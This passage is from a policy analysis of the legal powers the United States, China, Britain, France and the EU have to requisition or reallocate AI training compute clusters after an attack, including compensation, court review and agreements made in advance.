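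Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not have to win in court as long as the threat of an order was credible enough to change the company's behavior. After a strike, such a threat could work better than it did in February, because an owner that expected to lose in court, and would be paid the market price either way, might prefer to negotiate.

### Changing the Act

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would let the President use Title I only to deal with a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also extend the DPA to September 2031, ending the series of short extensions. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

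The new condition would make little difference after a strike, because the President can declare a national emergency within hours. It would have mattered more in February, when Hegseth was threatening a company over contract terms. Hegseth would have needed an emergency that the order was meant to address, although he might have found one among the many that Presidents have declared.

The bill's lead sponsor, Warren Davidson, also offered a longer version of the restriction as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and this version could matter more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would limit control over civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A developer could finish a large training run in that time. But a government that had taken most of the nation's chips for a race lasting several years would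 have to go back to Congress or return them.

### Agreements made before an emergency

Owners and the government could settle many of these questions in advance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies and other operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency, so that computing power would be ready for a major conflict. It is unclear whether the department has signed any such agreements.

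The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a good model for redirecting chips. American airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies, and in return they become eligible for its peacetime business. They must provide the aircraft within a day or two of being called up. The military called up aircraft for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The airlines still crew and maintain the planes, much as a cloud company would keep running its own cluster.

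A similar agreement for computing could name the clusters, set the price, specify who may use them and require the owner to rehearse a handover. The Action Plan proposes access for the Defense Department, so the agreement would need to state whether the department can pass its computing time on to a private developer. Without that clause, the government might need a new order under the Act to let the developer use the cluster.

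Several owners may also need to work together, for example to combine their clusters or to take one another's displaced customers. Competitors who divide up customers risk breaking antitrust law, but Section 708 of the Act gives them a defense if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Setting one up can take months. FEMA held a public meeting on an agreement for pandemic supplies in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. Section 708, like the protection from customers' lawsuits, stays in force if the rest of the Act lapses.

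### Other emergency laws

Several other laws allow the government to take property in an emergency, but most would be hard to apply to a data center. The National Emergencies Act only lets the President activate powers in other laws. The best known of those, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so the government could not use it to take an American company's cluster in Texas.

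Two older laws let the government take possession of factories, which the Defense Production Act no longer allows. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President can order goods that Congress has authorized solely for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, and can take over a plant that refuses to supply them. A similar law applies during a war or when one is imminent. Both laws cover articles and materials that a plant produces, so a court would have to accept that a trained model is such an article and that only the military would use it. Neither is obvious if the developer hopes to go back to selling its model to the public.

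Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President take control of facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. The definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to sending messages over wires. A government lawyer might argue that this covers a training cluster because traffic enters and leaves the data center by cable, but that reading is too broad, since it would also cover almost every office in the country.

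The Stafford Act, the federal disaster law, fits more closely. Its section on emergency preparedness lets the head of FEMA acquire materials and facilities "by condemnation or otherwise" and take possession immediately. Materials include equipment and components, and preparedness includes the emergency restoration of vital facilities after a man-made disaster. On the wording alone, this might even cover removing chips. But the government must be acting to deal with the disaster's effects on civilians. The government would find it much easier to justify taking servers to restore hospital records than to resume training a model that did not exist before the attack.

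Finally, the government can condemn land and buildings. In many cases it can take title as soon as it files a declaration with a court and deposits the estimated price. The procedure requires a law that authorizes the purchase, and it applies to real estate. The building, substation and cooling plant would probably qualify as real estate, but the owner would insist that racks on wheels are equipment. The government might therefore own a data center and still have to negotiate for the chips inside.

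### What the government would owe

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A priority order normally avoids the issue because the customer pays the regular price under a contract. Allocating a whole cluster could be a temporary taking, and the owner could then claim the market rent.

For six months' use of 1 million H100e, the rent would be:

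1,000,000 H100e × 4,380 hours × $2.74 = $12.0 billion

The price is the mid-October index for H100 rentals. At the rate Google agreed to pay SpaceX, about $4.58 per H100e-hour, the same use would cost $20 billion. The higher rate is for newer chips in a large cluster, which is probably closer to what a government would ask for. Both prices include the power and staff that a cloud company provides.

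The strike would push up chip rents, and the government and the owner would argue over whether the owner should benefit. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat the government took in wartime, the Supreme Court held that compensation need not include the rise in value caused by the government's own demand. An owner could answer that the enemy caused this shortage. If rent doubled, and half the increase came from the loss of the cluster and half from the government's search for a new one, a court would have the difficult job of separating the two.

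Market rent can be much less than what the owner loses. A company that used its chips to select advertisements could lose far more in sales than the chips would earn in rent, and courts generally do not award lost profits, though there are exceptions. Seven years after the Army took over a laundry in Omaha in 1942, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owners could also claim compensation for the customers they had lost.

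Some displaced users would have a stronger claim to compensation than others. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that had a valuable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the mill's whole output. In 1931 it allowed compensation to a paper company that lost the water it had leased at Niagara Falls. A tenant with a lease on an entire cluster looks more like the paper company, while a business that buys GPU-hours by the month looks more like the steel buyer and would probably get nothing from the government or the cloud company.

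Finding $12 billion is also a legal problem. That is nearly as much as Congress has appropriated for the Defense Production Act since 2020 (at least $13.1 billion), and almost all of that money was for other purposes. The stopgap law that keeps the Act in force also bars agencies from spending the money it provides on projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026, which might well include a new contract for a training cluster. Congress could appropriate emergency funds, or the developer could pay the rent itself. A developer that had rented the destroyed cluster might have the money if its contract let it stop paying rent once the building was destroyed.

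If a court later awards compensation, the money normally comes from a standing federal fund for judgments, so Congress doesn't need to hold a new vote. This gives allocation an advantage over buying computing time, because the government could take the cluster first and learn the cost years later.

### How soon a court could stop an order

To avoid prosecution, an owner that wanted to resist would probably comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days. If the judge acts without hearing the government, the order lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same period. The judge then decides whether to issue a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case.

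The steel companies went to court on the night of Truman's order, and the next day a judge refused to restrain the government. A second judge granted the companies an injunction on April 29, three weeks after the order, but an appeals court suspended it almost immediately. The government therefore kept the mills for eight weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled against the President on June 2.

Eight weeks matches the slowest estimate for transferring a cluster between willing companies. If courts handled a challenge the same way, the developer could start training before the final ruling. But it could not finish a frontier model in that time unless the run was nearly complete when the old cluster was destroyed.

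A judge asked to stop an order would consider whether the owner was likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and what the public interest required. The possibility of compensation weakens the owner's claim of irreparable harm, but the owner could argue that no payment would make up for falling behind other AI developers or letting a competitor's engineers see how it had built its systems. Soon after an attack, most judges would be reluctant to put those concerns ahead of the government's view of national defense.

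A priority order for cloud computing time would probably take effect on the first day and remain in force. A judge might pause an allocation order for a rival's private cluster for a few days or weeks while interpreting the statute. A judge would be most likely to block an order to remove chips, particularly since the removal would be hard to undo once the racks were in transit.

A court-ordered pause in the middle of a transfer would be the worst outcome for both companies. By the second week, the old user would have stopped work and the operator would have wiped the drives, but the new user would not have finished its tests. If a judge then froze the transfer for 14 days, neither company could train on the cluster. The government could reduce that risk by asking for a quick hearing before the operator erased anything, and by copying the old user's files to nearby storage while it waited.

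## Powers in China and Europe, and over chips abroad

China could take control of a private company's cluster on the day of a strike, and its courts would be unlikely to interfere. French law gives the government nearly as much power, but a judge can review an order within days. Britain would have to write emergency rules first, and the European Union can do little beyond speeding up orders for goods. None of them could rely on chips in another country if that country objected.

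### Who can order mobilization in China

In August 2026 China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law for the first time since passing it in 2010, and the new version took effect on October 1. 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) reproduces the text. Under Article 13, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on full or partial mobilization when there is a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests. The president then issues the order.

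If a direct threat requires an immediate response, Article 14 lets the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission use the law's powers without waiting for that decision, as long as they report to the Standing Committee at the same time. A foreign attack on a leading training cluster would almost certainly qualify.

The revision of China's mobilization law added the term "development interests". Kwiatkowski points out in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that the law does not define the term, and that it could cover sanctions or export controls. China could therefore use the law to centralize its chips without first losing any in an attack.

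OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), a Polish think tank analysis, concludes that the revision makes it much easier for the state to mobilize technology and digital resources quickly, though it does not consider the revision revolutionary. It also argues that the Communist Party leadership, rather than state bodies, now effectively makes the decision to mobilize. This shift would save little time after a strike, because Article 14 already allows the government to act first.

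### What the Chinese state can take

The 2010 law covered requisition, which is temporary use. The revised chapter adds expropriation, where the state keeps what it takes. According to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*, governments at county level and above can do either if reserves cannot meet the need in time. That condition should be easy to satisfy unless the state has a spare cluster.

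The April 2026 draft of the law, available as NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), sets out the procedure for requisition. Requisition covers facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. The draft does not name computing services, but a data center is plainly a facility and its racks are equipment. Because the definition includes property that someone only uses, a cluster's tenant and its owner would both have to cooperate.

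The draft exempts homes and household necessities, whatever welfare institutions need for the people in their care, and anything other laws protect. No data center would qualify under the first two exemptions. 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026), a report on a public lecture organized by a Nanjing district's mobilization office, confirms that the adopted law still has both. Kwiatkowski notes that foreign-invested companies have no exemption.

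Under the draft, a private AI developer could not request a cluster itself. The request has to come from the armed forces, the armed police or the militia, and the local government then carries it out. The army would have to request the cluster and let the developer use it, which would be easiest to justify if the developer was already working on a military project.

The Chinese draft is clearer than American law about changes to the hardware. It lets the government have requisitioned property modified to meet military needs, and the company doing the work has to finish on time. Such modifications could include rewiring an inference fleet for training. A company that refuses or delays a requisition first gets a deadline, after which the authorities can force it to comply and fine it.

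China also has a version of a priority order. Under Article 49 of the adopted law, companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must serve those customers first once mobilization begins. The list does not name computing power, but it is open-ended. In *让安全与发展实现双向赋能*, an article in the army's newspaper, 张 (2026) of the National Defense University counts computing power among the new resources for mobilization. Officials would therefore probably read the law as covering it, although they might have to argue that a trained model is a military product.

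### Compensation and the courts in China

The draft would entitle owners to "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses. *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) sets the same standard. The draft also requires the government to return requisitioned property promptly after use and restore its original function if it has been modified.

It is unclear whether the owner's lost rent counts as a direct loss. For a cluster the size of Huawei's Horinger data center, with about 78,000 H100e, six months' rent would be about $940 million at October's American rental price for H100s. If the state paid only for electricity, wages, repairs and wear, the owner would get much less. Kwiatkowski adds that the revision dropped a sentence under which the state paid for converting civilian property to military use, so the owner might have to pay for the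 new network too.

Kwiatkowski expects that Chinese courts will not help companies. The Administrative Litigation Law lets owners challenge requisitions and the compensation for them, but it excludes acts of state, such as those concerning national defense. A lawsuit also does not normally suspend the decision it challenges, so an owner might eventually win more money but would be unlikely to keep its cluster in the meantime.

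### Surveys and drills before an emergency

China's preparations could save more time than its power to requisition. Article 26 requires companies to give accurate, complete and timely information to a government survey of resources that could be mobilized, and the state to keep the results up to date. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟 2026), the legal scholar Li Weihai describes the survey as the way the state learns what resources it can mobilize. In a paper on Chinese military logistics, Richter and Rosen describe the databases China has built and is building to track such resources.

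If the survey covers individual clusters and not just each company's total, these records could give officials the kind of list the United States lacks. But companies may have a reason to understate what they own, now that the state can keep what it takes.

Article 47 requires companies with military research or production tasks to store the equipment, data and software they would need, train specialist teams and hold regular drills. The April draft required drills but not regular ones. If the drills included moving a training run to an unfamiliar cluster, China would learn how long a transfer takes.

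### Linking China's computing centers

China has been trying to connect its computing centers since well before the new law. In 2022 it started a program called East Data, West Computing, which directs data centers to eight national hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap power. In 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to give public computing centers common labels and interfaces, so that customers can find and use capacity anywhere in the country. The ministry aims to have most of this working by 2028. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (NPC Observer, 2026), has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

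Such a system would help a developer find free machines, open accounts and load its software. But the operator would still have to clear out the previous users and test the network at full load. I expect it would save two to four days of a two-week transfer. It could save more if the developer needed machines from several owners, because with common interfaces the developer would not have to adapt its software to each owner's machines. Research experiments and inference would benefit most.

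Connecting centers for a single pretraining run is more ambitious. In December 2025, Liu Yunjie, who leads a Chinese research network called the Future Network Test Facility, said that computing centers 2,000 kilometers apart could train together at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. He gave the example of a run with 500,000 steps in which the network would save 20 seconds per step, which adds up to almost four months.

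The 98% figure is plausible if the links have enough capacity, but it is weak evidence of how many chips the network could support at once. A shared booking system also can't get the different brands of chip in Chinese centers to work together in one training run. The network would help most if two or three sites already had similar chips and the developer had trained across them before the strike.

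### Britain

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament, including when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing laws may be too slow or too weak. Section 22 allows the regulations to provide for the requisition or confiscation of property, "with or without compensation". It does not name computing services, but "property" would include the machines, and the regulations could cover services as well.

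The regulations must be proportionate and help to prevent, control or mitigate the emergency. Restoring computing for the armed forces would be easy to justify, while resuming work on a commercial model would be harder.

Regulations made under this power also lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new ones, but a six-month training run would need at least six sets. Courts can strike down the regulations, including for violating the right to property under the Human Rights Act, so taking a cluster without any compensation would be risky. The government did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so officials would have to draft the first such regulations during a crisis.

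### France

France rewrote the requisition rules in its defense code in 2023. Under Article L. 2212-1, the cabinet can requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree when a present or foreseeable threat affects activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population or the country's territory. "Services" plainly includes computing services, though the article doesn't name them either. The same law lets the state require companies to fill military orders before other orders.

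Unlike an American priority order, a French requisition can cover engineers as well as machines. Compensation traditionally covers material, direct and certain losses, but not the profit the owner could have made.

In France, an emergency judge has 48 hours to rule on an order that appears to violate a fundamental freedom seriously and clearly. During a strike at the Grandpuits refinery near Paris in October 2010, a judge suspended an order that would have put nearly all the strikers back to work. Officials soon issued a narrower one, and France's highest administrative court let it stand within a week. The government used a different requisition law in that case, but a badly drafted order for a cluster might likewise delay it by days rather than months.

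### The European Union

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission to issue priority orders to some semiconductor factories, but only after the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, have declared a supply crisis. The factories are mainly those that received a special status or accepted this obligation in return for public support. The law concerns the supply of chips, so the Commission could not use it to take over a data center. Priority orders would not yield many accelerators either, because Nvidia's most advanced chips are made outside the EU.

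The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers a wider range of goods in an emergency. But it excludes semiconductors, and companies can decline the Commission's priority requests. Neither law mentions computing services. National governments are responsible for their own security, so a country that lost a cluster would have to rely mostly on its own laws.

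### What a government can demand from data centers abroad

A government has the most influence over foreign data centers that its own companies run. An American cloud company can start and stop jobs in Europe or the Gulf from an office in Seattle, so the U.S. government could order it to give a developer access without sending anyone abroad. It is less certain whether the Defense Production Act allows this, because American courts assume a law applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise.

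The CLOUD Act of 2018 explicitly requires American providers to hand over emails and other customer data they control, even if the data is stored abroad. The Defense Production Act has no comparable provision. The government could argue that it was regulating a company in Seattle and that the location of the servers did not matter, but a foreign subsidiary or landlord could raise separate objections.

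China would have a similar problem with chips abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia "uses" them under the draft law, so Beijing could order it to give China's leading developer access to them. But Beijing could not order the Malaysian company that rents them out to keep them running, and that company or the Malaysian government could end access within minutes.

The host country controls the building, the power and the cables. It can forbid a new use, require local staff to stop work, or requisition the site. Kwiatkowski notes that Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management" in 2023, when Western companies were trying to leave. A data center would be harder for the host to exploit than a brewery if the owner had locked the machines remotely and stopped supplying software and spare parts, but the owner still could not use the chips.

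The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, shows that a government with legal power over a company's headquarters may be unable to make its factories abroad deliver. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister issued an order under a 1952 law to gain power over the company's decisions. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's operations there, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The minister suspended the order in November.

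Agreements made in peacetime would make it easier to redirect data centers in friendly countries. They could specify which clusters the home government may redirect, whether the host may keep some capacity, and who protects the model's weights. Without an agreement, a developer might do better to move inference to foreign sites and use the freed chips at home for training. Users would still get answers, the host would have less reason to object, and the unreleased model could stay in the home country.

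### Foreign customers with capacity at home

A government can also take domestic chips that foreign customers are renting. This may be politically easier than displacing domestic companies, but it can damage relations with allies. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that its shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire. The seizure caused great anger in the empire, which entered the war on Germany's side that autumn, although it also had other reasons.

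Foreign customers can have a claim to compensation. In 1917 the United States requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian owners, and in 1922 an international tribunal awarded Norway about $12 million. Norway had to take up the case for its shipowners, and a government might not do that for every business that lost its cloud contract. The award came five years after the United States took the ships, so the claim did not slow the requisition.

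If an ally's banks or hospitals lost their American computing, that ally could respond by taking American companies' clusters on its own territory. A government that planned to use both foreign customers' capacity at home and its own companies' chips abroad might therefore lose the chips abroad if it took the foreign customers' capacity.

### Whether broader powers would speed up recovery

The table compares the systems for a single cluster. The starting times are estimates for a government that has prepared its orders.

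| | Earliest start | What the state can take | Compensation | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Same day in some emergencies, otherwise up to three weeks | Priority service, arguably sole use | Contract price or market rent | Can pause an order within days |
| China | Same day | Use or ownership | Fair and reasonable, for direct losses | Unlikely to delay a transfer |
| Britain | A few days | Whatever the regulations cover | Set by the regulations | Can strike down the regulations |
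| France | A day or two | Goods, services and people's work | Direct losses, not lost profit | Emergency ruling in 48 hours |
| European Union | Probably weeks | Priority for certain goods | A fair price | EU courts |

China could transfer chips at most about three weeks faster than the United States if the American owner takes all the time it has to answer an ordinary priority order. If the technical work takes two weeks, the transfer would take five weeks in the United States and two in China. The difference would almost disappear if the United States could use its six-hour deadline and no court intervened.

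Uncooperative staff could easily lose more time than that. If the technicians at the Chinese site did the minimum and the technical work took five weeks instead of two, the Chinese transfer would no longer be faster than the American one. Even the willing companies at Colossus 1 planned a handover of four to eight weeks. American technicians could also deliberately work slowly, but an owner that has agreed to a contract has less reason to let them.

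China has some power over the staff. The draft law lets the state call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defense service, with no age limits for people with special skills. Those called up would keep their normal pay. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) lists telecommunications and cybersecurity among the industries that the adopted law obliges to serve. Cloud computing is not on the list, though China's telecommunications companies run many computing centers. The service must support military operations, deal with the effects of war or help keep order, so the training would need a clear military purpose.

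Compulsion works best for tasks that are easy to check. An official can see whether a refinery worker has opened a valve or a technician has plugged in a cable. It is much harder to tell whether a network engineer is really trying to find out why a training run keeps stopping, especially if only a few people understand the system. The government could bring in engineers from elsewhere, but they would need time to learn the site.

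Paying people well might therefore save more time than threatening them. A bonus of $100,000 for each of 200 engineers and technicians would cost $20 million, about 1% of a month's rent for 1 million H100s. The state could pay part of each bonus only if the new developer's training run reaches its normal speed by an agreed date.
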